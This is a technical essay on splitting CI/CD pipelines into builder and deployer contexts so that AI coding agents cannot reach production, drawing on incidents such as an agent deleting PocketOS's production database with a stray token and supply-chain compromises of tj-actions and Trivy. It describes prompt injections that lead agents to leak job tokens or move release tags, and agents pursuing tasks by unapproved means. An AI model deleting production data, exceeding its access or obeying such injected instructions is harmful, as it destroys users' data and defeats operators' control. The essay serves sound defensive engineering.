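# Separating build and deployment credentials and networks so that an AI agent cannot reach deployment targets

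## Delivery pipelines, their credentials and the AI agents working in them

A delivery pipeline is a series of automated steps that test a change to a program's source code, package the result and install it where people use it. Each run needs credentials, such as keys and tokens, to access the code repository, the package registries and, at the end, the live servers. Some teams now run AI agents inside their pipelines to review changes, sort bug reports or write code.

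Separating build from deployment can limit what such an agent can do to users. The pattern splits the pipeline into two contexts. In the builder context, people and agents write, test and build code, with access to the repository and to a store for finished software. The deployer context has its own credentials and its own network routes to the deployment targets. A deployment target is anything whose change reaches users, such as a server, a cluster, a production database or a public package registry. Many ordinary pipelines have no such split.

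### One change, from commit to production

When a developer at an online shop makes a one-line correction to the shipping costs, they record it as a commit and push it to the team's repository, a store on the hosting service GitHub that records every version of the code. They push with a personal credential, typically an SSH key or a personal access token, which often gives access to far more than one project. According to *Compromised runners*, a page of GitHub's security documentation, an SSH key on a personal account gives read and write access to all of that person's repositories and to those they can reach through an organisation. A deploy key gives access to only one repository.

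The push starts a workflow, a file of automated steps that the team keeps in the repository with the code. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, reads the file and runs the jobs in it. A job is a group of steps that run on the same machine, called the runner. According to GitHub's primer on Actions, each job gets a fresh virtual machine, while the steps within a job share the same files and environment. One job can still pass files to another.

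GitHub automatically creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN for every job. The token is limited to the repository that holds the workflow and expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Within that repository, it can have the same power as a person with write access, including the ability to change code and releases. A workflow can declare narrower permissions for the token, but anyone with write access can edit the workflow file and raise them again.

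Other credentials are supplied as secrets, which are values that GitHub encrypts and stores for a repository, an organisation or an environment (a named target such as "production"), then passes to a job that refers to them. Most secrets are long-lived, so a stolen copy works from any machine until somebody revokes it. A short-lived token such as GITHUB_TOKEN is much less useful to an attacker the next day, but GitHub points out that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second, while the job is still running. GitHub also masks secrets in the job's logs, but acknowledges that this is not a true security boundary. A command can print a secret in two halves, and the filter will not recognise either half.

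The job then downloads the shop's dependencies, the packages by other people that its code relies on. Public packages usually need no credential, but private ones need a token that permits reading. Packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, have long been able to run their own scripts during installation, with access to whatever the job could reach. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, described in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* how attackers used these scripts to steal credentials, and announced that version 12 of npm would disable them by default. A malicious package can still act later, when the tests or the program itself call it.

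The workflow has dependencies too. Its steps often call ready-made actions from other repositories. The workflow file can refer to an action by a tag, which is a name such as "v4" that the action's maintainer can move from one commit to another, or by a commit hash, which is computed from the content and cannot be moved. If the shop uses a tag, the code its workflow runs can change without anyone there editing the file. GitHub (2026), in its March roadmap for Actions security, acknowledged that because tags are widely used, a change to a compromised action can spread at once to every workflow that refers to it.

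If the tests pass, the job builds an artifact, in this case a container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run. The image can also be identified either by its content, using a digest, or by a name, using a tag. Software computes the digest from the image's bytes, normally with SHA-256, a function that turns an input of any size into 256 bits. Changing one byte of the image changes the digest, so a request by digest returns those exact bytes or an error. A matching digest shows that the bytes are the same, not that they are harmless. A tag such as "shop:latest" can point to one image in the morning and another in the afternoon, and a request by tag returns whichever image it points to at that moment.

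The job uploads the image to the build registry, the team's internal store for finished artifacts. The credential for this step allows writing to the registry, which in many set-ups includes moving tags.

Last comes deployment. Something has to order the cloud provider to replace the running copies of the shop with the new image, and the credential for that order is the most valuable in the pipeline. Many teams have kept it as a long-lived secret. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* sets out the alternative, in which the job proves its identity instead of presenting a stored key:

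1. The team tells the cloud provider in advance which workflows may act in which role.
2. When the job runs, GitHub issues an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository, the branch, the workflow and, where there is one, the environment.
3. The job presents this statement to the cloud provider, which compares it with the conditions that the team set, for example that the job must belong to the environment "prod" of one particular repository.
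4. If they match, the provider returns an access token that works only for the duration of the job.

The role determines what the job may then do. If the role can create new credentials, the token's short life gives little protection, because a thief can use those few minutes to make a long-lasting key.

A small team can run all of these steps in a single job. This is the simplest arrangement, but it puts the production credential on the same machine as code downloaded from strangers.

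### When the product is a library

Unlike the shop, a library (a package that other programmers build into their own software) has no servers, but for the people who depend on it, release is deployment. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* contrasts the new procedure with a direct publish, which makes a version available to consumers immediately. Any build that accepts the new version will then fetch it and run it. A token that can publish to npm therefore belongs with the credentials for the production servers.

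Since May 2026 npm has offered staged publishing, an optional control that separates uploading a package from releasing it. The pipeline can only upload the package to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with a second authentication factor before anyone can install it. Trusted publishing, an older measure, replaces the long-lived npm token with the kind of identity exchange that cloud providers use. This removes a secret that could be stolen, but it does not help when an attacker controls the pipeline. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) documents ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance, the signed record of which source and build process produced a package. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another such package a few weeks later.

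Some ecosystems have no separate publishing credential to protect. A version of a Go module is essentially a tag in its repository, and Packagist, the PHP registry, can pick up new tags automatically. Anyone who can push tags to such a repository can release the library, so giving an agent write access to the repository also gives it access to a deployment target.

### An agent inside the job

A conventional workflow step is a script that people can review before it runs. It may contain errors, but it makes the same ones each time. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads its input, chooses a command, and uses the result to choose the next one, so nobody can review its commands before it starts.

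To be useful in a pipeline, the agent has to read text by people the team has no reason to trust. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing attacks on such agents in live workflows. It lists descriptions of proposed changes, bug reports from anonymous users, comments in the code of dependencies, and web pages as sources of this text. The same agent inherits the job's access, so it holds the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, runs shell commands on the runner and posts comments that outsiders can see. In some configurations it can also start further workflows.

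GitHub's *Under the hood* says that, by default, everything in an action runs in the same trust domain, so a job's steps are not isolated from one another. Tokens and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that all processes on the machine can see. An agent with a shell can search those files, SSH keys, workflow logs, and /proc, the part of a Linux system that exposes the state of running processes. It can then send whatever it finds to an outside server or write it into a public comment. This openness was a defensible convenience for scripts, but it means that an agent reviewing code in a job's second step can reach a deployment key the team meant for the last step. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own product for running agents in Actions, is designed on the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, and it keeps secrets out of the agent's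 container.

### How common this is

Agents are used much more for writing code than in the pipelines that deliver it. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in the files, commits and pull requests of GitHub projects. They conservatively estimate that 72% of 12,794 recently created projects had such traces, compared with 26% of older ones.

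The best measurement for pipelines comes from *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), which searched the workflow histories of about 196,000 active repositories in October 2026. It detected agent workflows in 6,345 repositories, or roughly 3%, some of which had since removed them. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among the rest. The two studies sampled different kinds of project, so their percentages can be compared only roughly, but the gap between the studies is too wide for sampling alone to explain.

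Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. They counted files rather than repositories, and a file may never have run. The figures still probably undercount agents in pipelines, because teams increasingly start agents by other means. Ogenrwot and colleagues report that the share of new agent workflows using a vendor's ready-made action fell from 74% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter of 2026, with direct command-line calls and GitHub Agentic Workflows making up most of the difference.

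Most of these workflows are for review (38%) or triage, the sorting of incoming reports (34%), and only about 6% implement changes. Their credentials may still allow more than these tasks need. Of the agent workflows that an issue or a comment can start, 85% restrict who may trigger them, but only 19% declare what the job's token may do. The others use the default permissions set by the repository or organisation, which may be narrow, but the workflow file doesn't show whether they are.

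### Where the harm comes from

An agent can do damage by mistake, without anyone intending harm. For example, an agent asked to repair a failing test might find a database address in the environment, assume it belongs to a test database and delete the tables.

An AI agent can also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, or pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody approved. GitHub's engineers write in *Under the hood* that agents are "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means" and may try to break out of the constraints on them. The engineers build such systems, but they give no measured rate, and their observation concerns unapproved means more than unapproved goals. Still, an agent that has decided a blocked deployment is preventing it from finishing its task already has a reason to look for deployment credentials.

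Someone else can also steer the agent through prompt injection, in which the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document under review as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts have authority. The attacker therefore needs no account with special rights. In an example from Isbarov and colleagues, the attacker uses the description of a proposed change to tell the reviewing agent to print a setting that contains the job's token and paste the output into its reply.

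These cases call for different remedies in the agent itself, and they are not equally dangerous, because an attacker chooses the most damaging target while a mistake affects one at random. But the agent's access is the same in all three. A production server that receives a valid credential over an open connection carries out the command, whatever led the agent to send it. The agent can directly do only what its credentials and network routes allow, and a team can restrict those without first determining whether the agent is careless, wilful or deceived.

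A compromised dependency has the same reach without an agent, because a malicious package running in the job can read the same variables and files. So can a malicious script added through a stolen account. The scale of that problem became clear in November 2026. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign discovered by the security company Aikido. The attacker used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to test for write access in 61,764 repositories, then pushed a credential-stealing script into existing workflows, new workflows, or the step that installs npm packages. The script ran in more than 1,800 repositories. The attacker reversed the change within a minute, then deleted the record of the run.

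The script stole the workflows' secrets and cloud credentials and used them to enter the victims' cloud accounts, where it created long-lived access keys at Amazon and registered new trusted identities in Microsoft's Azure. The Azure identities let the compromised repository's workflows keep signing in after the owners had replaced every token. Automated publishing also put the script into a Packagist package, so anyone who installed that version got a compromised dependency. None of this required a language model, so a team that has never used an AI agent in its pipeline has much the same reason to keep deployment credentials out of its build jobs.

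## What it means that an agent cannot reach a deployment target

An agent can change a deployment target directly, by sending the command itself, or indirectly, by altering something that a process with deployment rights later acts on. A team can eliminate the direct way but can only put checks on the indirect one.

### Direct reach

A context has direct reach to a target when it holds a credential with authority over that target and has a network route to the target's endpoint, the address where the target accepts commands. More exactly, a context has direct reach if there is some credential and some endpoint such that:

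- the context can use the credential,
- the context can open a connection to the endpoint, and
- the endpoint accepts that credential as authority to change the target.

A credential is useful only if the job has a network route to a service that accepts it. A database password, for example, does not help a job that can connect only to the cloud provider's management service.

Besides the credentials someone deliberately gave it, a context can use keys in any file it can read, tokens it can request, and any new credentials those tokens can create. A target can also have more than one endpoint. A hosted database usually has a port for queries and a separate provider API through which an administrator can restore or delete the whole database, and a firewall around the port does not restrict access to the API.

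Some internal systems require no credential and accept commands from any machine on their own network. The machine's address then serves as the credential, so every job with a network route to such a system has direct reach.

An agent needs both a credential and a network route to reach a deployment target directly, so removing either one is enough to stop it. Removing both protects against a single mistake, such as a developer pasting a key into a configuration file, or an administrator opening a firewall rule to investigate a fault and forgetting to close it. This works only if the two protections can't fail together, so it is risky to set a job's secrets and its network rules in one file, where a single bad edit could undo both.

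Removing the credential protects against a thief better than removing the network route does. An attacker who finds a production key in a builder context with no route to production can copy the key and use it from another machine, unless the target accepts connections only from the deployer's network. An attacker who has a route but no key still has to find a key or a flaw in the endpoint.

### The PocketOS deletion

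PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the company's trial copy of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and deleted the production volume with a single API call, all in nine seconds.

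Later accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key and then looked for the backups. Both parties to the incident say it was a Railway token. Crane says he had created it to add and remove custom domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived API token on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account. The agent did not search for the backups either, because the same call removed them from view along with the volume. Railway had other copies off site, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, reported that both companies said the data had been restored.

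Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which a customer could narrow to one environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. They are partly talking about different limits. Crane wanted a token that could edit domains but not delete volumes, whereas the tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work. Even so, a token for staging alone would presumably have failed against a production volume.

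The incident meets the definition of direct reach because the developer's machine was a builder context, the token had authority over the production volume, and the machine could reach Railway's public API over an ordinary internet connection. Crane did not know that the token could delete a database, but direct reach depends on what the endpoint accepts, not on what the token's owner intended.

Separating networks would have been impractical here. The agent called a management API at a public address, so it could have deleted the volume even if PocketOS had kept its database on a private network. Blocking that address on the developer's machine would have prevented the deletion, but also legitimate work on staging through the same API. The practical fix was to keep the token off the machine or limit its permissions. Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, which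 makes such a mistake recoverable, but an agent with the same token could still make it.

### Indirect reach

A context has indirect reach to a target when it can write or start something that changes what the deployer does to that target. It might write to a store, such as the code repository, the build registry or the files that describe a deployment. It might also set off a trigger, for example by pushing to a certain branch or creating a tag, either of which may start a release.

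An agent can reach a target indirectly through several steps. For example, it may have no access to the build registry but be able to edit source code that the build job turns into an artifact and stores there. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), discuss the same difficulty with file permissions. To find out whether a user could ever access a file, an administrator has to check whether the user has access now, whether the user can change who has access, whether the user can change who may make that change, and so on.

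The most dangerous path to a deployment target is through the instructions the deployer runs. If the deploy job runs a script from a branch that the agent can edit, the agent can add commands that will run with the deployer's credentials. The agent has to wait for the next deployment, but otherwise it has the same access as if it held the production key.

A team can't remove all indirect reach, because then no change would get to users. This rules out what Saltzer and Schroeder call "complete isolation", in which no information or control can flow between compartments. An agent therefore cannot reach a deployment target if its context has no direct reach to the target and every indirect path goes through a check the agent cannot alter.

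### Four jobs in one context, then in two

Suppose the online shop also publishes an npm package that lets partners show its catalogue on their own sites. The shop's deployment targets are now its servers, its customer database and the npm package. Its pipeline has four jobs. In the first, an agent reviews and repairs code. The second tests the code, the third builds the artifacts, and the fourth deploys them.

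At first, all four jobs run on one permanent runner inside the production network, and the workflow passes every secret to every job. The shop then splits the pipeline into a builder context, which runs the agent, test and build jobs, each on its own machine, and a deployer context, which runs the deploy job. The test and build jobs fetch outside packages from a mirror, an internal copy of the public registries.

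| Job | Credentials | Routes | Writable stores | Targets in direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared:** agent, test, build and deploy alike | Repository, build registry, servers, database, npm | Internet and production network | Repository, build registry, the runner's disk | 3 each |
| **Split:** agent | Repository (proposed changes only), language model | Repository host, model provider | Branches for proposed changes | 0 |
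| **Split:** test | Repository (read only) | Repository host, package mirror | Test results | 0 |
| **Split:** build | Repository (read only), build registry | Repository host, package mirror, build registry | Build registry | 0 |
| **Split:** deploy | Build registry (read only), servers, database, npm | Build registry and the three targets | Deployment log | 3 |

The split reduces the number of combinations of a job and a target that the job can change directly from twelve to three, all belonging to the job meant to make those changes.

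The agent, the test job and the build job still have indirect reach to all three targets. The agent can propose code that ends up in them, the test job can report a pass for a change that failed, and the build job can store an artifact that doesn't match the source. These are their only routes, and the shop can put a check on each. In the shared context, such checks would have achieved little, since any job could have skipped them and used the production credentials.

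### The Grafana Labs intrusion

In May 2026 an intruder spent more than two days inside the builder context of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Malicious code from the TanStack compromise, an attack on a family of npm packages, ran on the company's runners and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs (2026) said that it quickly replaced many workflow tokens but missed one, and later found that it had wrongly cleared a workflow as unaffected. The intruder used the missed token to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

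Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment, with no unauthorised access to customer production systems. The security firm Mandiant queried the company's logs and found no evidence of tampering in Grafana Labs' public organisations or the production repositories it delivers to users.

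A separated pipeline should produce this result, but Grafana Labs does not explain what kept the intruder out of production. The short-lived tokens and compartmentalised vaults for secrets that it introduced after an earlier incident in 2025 may have helped. The intruder may also have wanted source code to hold for ransom and never tried to go further. Even if an audit of logs shows that nobody got into production, a serious attempt might have succeeded.

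Some entries in the review's timeline also fit poorly with a clean split. The intruder began making commits through the company's delivery bot on 14 May, and Grafana Labs finished reverting the changes on 17 May. The company says its codebase was not altered, which is consistent with those commits only if they were in repositories that do not ship to users. Either way, the intruder's write access was a possible indirect route to deployment targets, and malicious workflows did run.

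Until 27 May, some repositories also pushed container images straight to Docker Hub, a public registry. When users download those images from the registry, it is a deployment target, and a builder context that can push to it can reach that target directly. Grafana Labs determined that the Docker Hub credentials had not been compromised, so this route did no harm, but separation was not the reason. The company has since switched those repositories to a Google Cloud registry. For the company's cloud platform, the review supports only the claim that the intrusion stopped at GitHub.

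Another missed credential led to a worse outcome. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used an unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, a gateway between programs and language models, to steal GitHub tokens. They then took over a release pipeline and published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package stole credentials and installed a backdoor on users' machines.

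### The argument for the pattern

The case for separation rests on three premises:

1. The agent can act only through what its context holds.
2. The builder context holds nothing with authority over a deployment target.
3. Every builder output that the deployer consumes passes a check that the agent cannot alter.

If all three are true, the agent can change a target only by producing something that passes the check. The main attraction of this argument is that it holds even if the agent misbehaves. Something that passes the check could still be harmful.

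One objection to the claim that an agent can act only through its context is that agents also act through people. Suppose an agent writes a review comment telling a maintainer to run a certain command to repair a failed deployment. If a maintainer with production access runs the command, the agent has changed production without any credential of its own. Defenders of the pattern can fairly reply that the maintainer was acting as a deployer, so the comment was a builder output and should have gone through a check. But the only check was the maintainer's judgement, which the comment had already influenced.

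A team may be unable to establish that the builder context holds nothing with authority over a target, because it may not find everything the context holds. Crane knew about his token but not about its powers. Grafana Labs missed a credential while it was looking for leaked ones. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) describes how someone copied about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec, using a token that was linked to the TanStack attack and belonged to a former employee's account. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that every possible threat has been anticipated. A search that finds no stray key may have missed one, and a single key is enough to make the premise false. This is a good reason to remove the network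 route as well.

The premise about checks faces a different problem, because an agent that cannot alter a check may still be able to pass it. A signature can show which build produced an artifact, and a test suite can show that the program handles the cases its writers thought of, but neither rules out a harmful program. The ten malicious npm versions that carried valid provenance had an accurate record of their origin, and a carefully written backdoor can also pass tests and human review.

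### Where the idea comes from

Operating system designers worked out most of this long before delivery pipelines existed. Saltzer and Schroeder define a domain as the set of objects that a principal (a user or program with its own permissions) can currently access directly. They define a protected subsystem as a collection of procedures and data that other programs can use only through designated entry points. The deployer is a protected subsystem because the builder can hand it an artifact but cannot access its keys.

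Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. A production server follows this principle if it requires both a valid credential and a connection from the deployer's network.

Checking what crosses the boundary closely resembles an earlier model in Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error in their records. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. Data from outside, such as figures that a clerk types in, is unconstrained until a certified procedure either turns it into valid data or rejects it. An artifact arriving at the deployer from the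 builder is likewise unconstrained until it is checked. The model also bars whoever certifies a procedure from running it, and for a similar reason an agent should not be able to edit the check on its own work.

The nearest working model is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote servers. It once needed the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on a Unix machine, so a bug almost anywhere in the program could give an attacker the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how the program was divided. A small privileged process called the monitor starts a child process that has no privileges and can access only an empty directory. The child handles all the network traffic and sends the monitor a request when it needs a privileged operation. The monitor checks whether the request is valid at the current stage of the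 login and shuts down if it isn't. The child has no access to the server's private key and can only send the monitor requests to sign something with it.

After the split, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. Provos and colleagues reviewed known security holes in OpenSSH and found that the new design would have contained them. One of these was in zlib, a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. A delivery pipeline faces a similar problem when a build job runs a compromised dependency.

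They acknowledged two weaknesses. An attacker who controls the child can send malformed requests to try to find a bug in the monitor. The child can still open local network connections and take advantage of machines that trust its address, which is one reason to separate a pipeline's networks as well as its credentials.

A pipeline is also weaker than OpenSSH because its deployer receives an entire program, and no check can determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. OpenSSH's monitor answers only a short list of requests with a fixed form, so it can check each one strictly. Separation therefore protects the deployer's keys about as well as it protected OpenSSH's, but it protects much less against harmful content in what the deployer accepts.

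### Four controls that are easy to confuse with it

A sandbox restricts what a process can do on the machine where it runs, such as which files it can open. It can help enforce a builder context by hiding a key or blocking a route. But if the production key is inside the sandbox and the route is open, the agent can still deploy. Provos and colleagues noticed a similar problem with login services. A sandbox cannot detect whether a user has logged in, so it has to allow everything a logged-in user might do. A sandbox around a job that builds and deploys must likewise allow deployment, even when the command comes from a deceived agent.

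Least privilege is the rule that every program should have only the privileges its task requires. A single job that both builds and deploys requires the production key, so a team can follow the rule and still leave the key where the agent can reach it. Splitting the job lets the agent work in a build job that doesn't need the key.

Under separation of duty, one person makes a change and another approves it. This approval offers little protection if the agent works on a machine that holds the production key, because the agent can deploy without asking either person. Conversely, a developer who works alone cannot split duties but can still keep separate contexts for building and deploying.

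Instructions telling an agent not to deploy are the weakest of these controls because they don't change what it can access. PocketOS had safety rules in its project configuration, and Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause, but the rule it quoted prohibited only destructive git commands, such as overwriting a repository's history, that the user had not asked for. Deleting a volume through a hosting provider's API is not a git command, so an agent could have followed the rule and still made the call. The call would have failed if the agent had not had a token with authority over the production volume.

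## The builder context and the injection attacks that enter through it

A team should expect some attacks on its builder context to succeed. Jobs there download packages and run workflow steps written by other people, and an AI agent running there may read text from anyone who can open an issue. The team can block some of these routes and restrict others, but it also has to decide in advance what an attacker who gets in will have access to.

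### What a builder needs and what it should never hold

Building software takes four kinds of access:

| Access | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Fetch the source code | This repository only |
| Propose changes | Push a branch and open a pull request, GitHub's form for suggesting a change | Proposal branches only, no tags |
| Download dependencies | Install packages | Read only, through a mirror where possible |
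| Write to the build registry | Store the finished artifact | One path, with no right to overwrite or delete |

No single job needs all four. In the online shop's split pipeline, the agent proposes changes and the build job writes to the registry. The ban on overwriting prevents a builder from swapping a stored artifact after someone has approved it. An agent also needs a key for its language model. A thief could use that key to run up a large bill, but not to change the shop.

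The builder context should never hold:

- credentials for production servers, clusters or databases, or for the cloud accounts that manage them
- tokens that can publish to a public registry such as npm, PyPI or Docker Hub
- keys that sign releases
- the right to push to the main branch, or to create or move release tags
- the right to change workflow files, repository settings or branch rules without review
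- a personal access token, whether it belongs to a developer or a bot account, that works in other repositories
- any means of obtaining these, such as permission to request an identity token that a deployment role accepts.

Every command the agent runs inherits the machine's access, so leaving such a credential on the machine is unsafe even if the agent has no reason to use it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this inherited access ambient authority and tests it with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Without defences, the agent used a shell in 40% of runs of a task that needed only file access, and in 90% of runs of another scenario it followed instructions planted in a repository file. It behaved unsafely in every run of the other two scenarios, one involving secrets in environment variables and the other a pipeline script that sent secrets out. Goel ran each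 scenario only ten times and designed all four to illustrate these risks, so the rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Why a proposal branch and not the main branch

The main branch holds the code the team has accepted. Deployments usually start from it, and later jobs take their workflow files and agent instructions from it. An agent that can push to the main branch can therefore change what the deployer installs without anyone reviewing the change first. If the agent can push only to a proposal branch, its work stays there until somebody merges it.

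GitHub's permission to write to a repository's contents covers all of its branches and tags, so a token that can push a proposal branch can also push to the main branch or move a release tag unless the team adds rules to protect them.

Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow without such rules, in which Claude repairs failing tests after reading the error log. A pull request added a test whose error message contained an instruction to move the release tag "v1.0.0" to the newest commit. When the request came from the repository owner's account, the agent moved the tag in all five runs, so anyone installing that version by its tag would have received code that nobody had reviewed. The workflow never started when the request came from an outsider's copy of the repository, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for, so the researchers dropped the attack from their results.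 A compromised dependency could presumably print the same message into the log of a trusted developer's run.

Pushing to a proposal branch can start a workflow, and GitHub may take the workflow file from that same branch. If the workflow's job receives deployment secrets, an agent whose token is allowed to edit workflow files can add a step that prints them. The team has to keep those secrets away from jobs on proposal branches or have the agent work in a fork (a separate copy of the repository), because GitHub withholds the original repository's secrets from ordinary pull-request workflows that start from a fork.

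### Dependencies and install scripts

A package that runs a script during installation gives its author a quick way into a build. According to JFrog's *npm v12's Biggest Security Change*, a series of npm campaigns relied on these scripts running automatically, and the malware stole npm tokens to try to spread to other packages.

Version 12 of npm, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) declared generally available in July, runs a dependency's scripts only if the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that the block also stops npm from automatically compiling native code, which it would otherwise do even for a package with no script of its own. Version 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses by default. A package from a Git repository could include a configuration file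 that replaced the Git program, allowing the package's code to run even when the developer had switched scripts off.

npm records the approvals in package.json, an ordinary file in the repository. An agent that can edit the file can propose an approval for any package it likes, so a reviewer should read a new entry there as carefully as a new workflow step. The default also protects only projects that upgrade, and only during installation. GitHub has also made Dependabot, its service for proposing dependency updates, wait until a release is three days old before suggesting it, which gives other people time to notice malicious code of any kind. Security updates skip the wait.

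Suppose a malicious package runs in the shop's build job. If the job holds the shop's npm token, the attacker can publish a new version of the catalogue package and use it to attack the shop's partners. If the job holds only a builder's credentials, the attacker can copy the source code, use the job's repository token until it expires, and tamper with the artifact being built. Tampering is still dangerous, but the attacker must then get the bad artifact past the deployer's checks, and a stolen token isn't enough to do that.

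GitHub is also reducing what a stolen npm token can do. Some tokens let automated jobs publish without a second authentication factor. GitHub expects these tokens to lose direct publishing from about January 2027. They will still be able to read private packages and upload a version to the staging queue, where a person has to approve it. A token left in a builder context will then be much less useful to an attacker, even if the team changes nothing, though removing it is still safer.

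### Third-party actions and the tj-actions compromise

Teams often pay less attention to the actions their workflows call than to the packages their program uses, but both run with the job's access. In March 2025 attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a small action that lists the files a change has touched. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the attack through several projects:

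1. The attackers got in through a workflow of SpotBugs, a bug-finding tool, in November 2024. They moved between its repositories until they obtained access to reviewdog, a project that makes actions for checking code.
2. They moved tags of the action reviewdog/action-setup to a malicious commit.
3. A workflow in the tj-actions/changed-files repository ran a code-checking action, which in turn called reviewdog/action-setup. The malicious code read the secrets on that runner, including a personal access token for the project's bot account.
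4. With this token, the attackers added a commit to a genuine pull request from Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies. They disguised the commit as Renovate's own, and the repository merged it automatically.
5. They then moved the action's existing tags to the malicious commit, so every workflow that called the action by one of those tags ran their code.

That code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log. In a public repository, anyone could read them there.

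Paganini's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised* quotes the maintainers, who said they had stored the bot's token as an Actions secret, have since revoked it, and will no longer use personal access tokens in any of their projects. Moving an action's tag releases new code to everyone who uses that tag, so this token was a deployment credential, and the project kept it where a code checker could read it. Without the token, the attackers would have had code running in one project's build job but no obvious way to reach that project's users.

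A proposal branch would not have helped much, because the repository merged Renovate's pull requests without human review. The attack was also hard to detect, because GitHub's audit log, as Gil and colleagues found, does not record pushed tags for organisations on its free tier.

OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports over 23,000 affected repositories. Gil and colleagues use the same figure for repositories that used the action, which is the safer reading because a repository lost secrets only if its workflow ran the malicious version in a job with access to secrets. OSV dates that version to 14 and 15 March. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, personal access tokens, npm tokens and private keys among the exposed secrets, though an action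 that lists changed files needs none of these.

The attackers first targeted agentkit, an open-source project of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. According to Gil and colleagues, the attackers could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish its packages, and then turned to the much broader attack.

Calling an action by commit hash protects a workflow against a moved tag, but the hash fixes only the action's own files. If those files call another action by tag, as happened with reviewdog, the second action can still change. A team would have to check the whole chain of calls for every action it uses, and again at every update. It is usually easier to keep anything worth stealing out of the job.

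### Scanners, Trivy and LiteLLM

A security scanner is outside code, even if it seems safe to run next to release credentials. Teams update it often because an old scanner misses new vulnerabilities. In March 2026, Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, became the source of a much larger attack.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first intrusion to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and took a privileged token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action to malicious commits. They also used a bot account to start the project's release automation, which published a malicious version of the scanner. The automation held the publishing key, so the attackers did not need their own copy.

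The malicious action stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub-hosted runners, it used the machines' passwordless administrator rights to search the runner's memory for secrets, so passing a secret to only one step of a job would not have protected it. If the action could not send the stolen data to the attackers' server, it tried to upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's account. This fallback required a personal access token, because a job's default GITHUB_TOKEN cannot create repositories.

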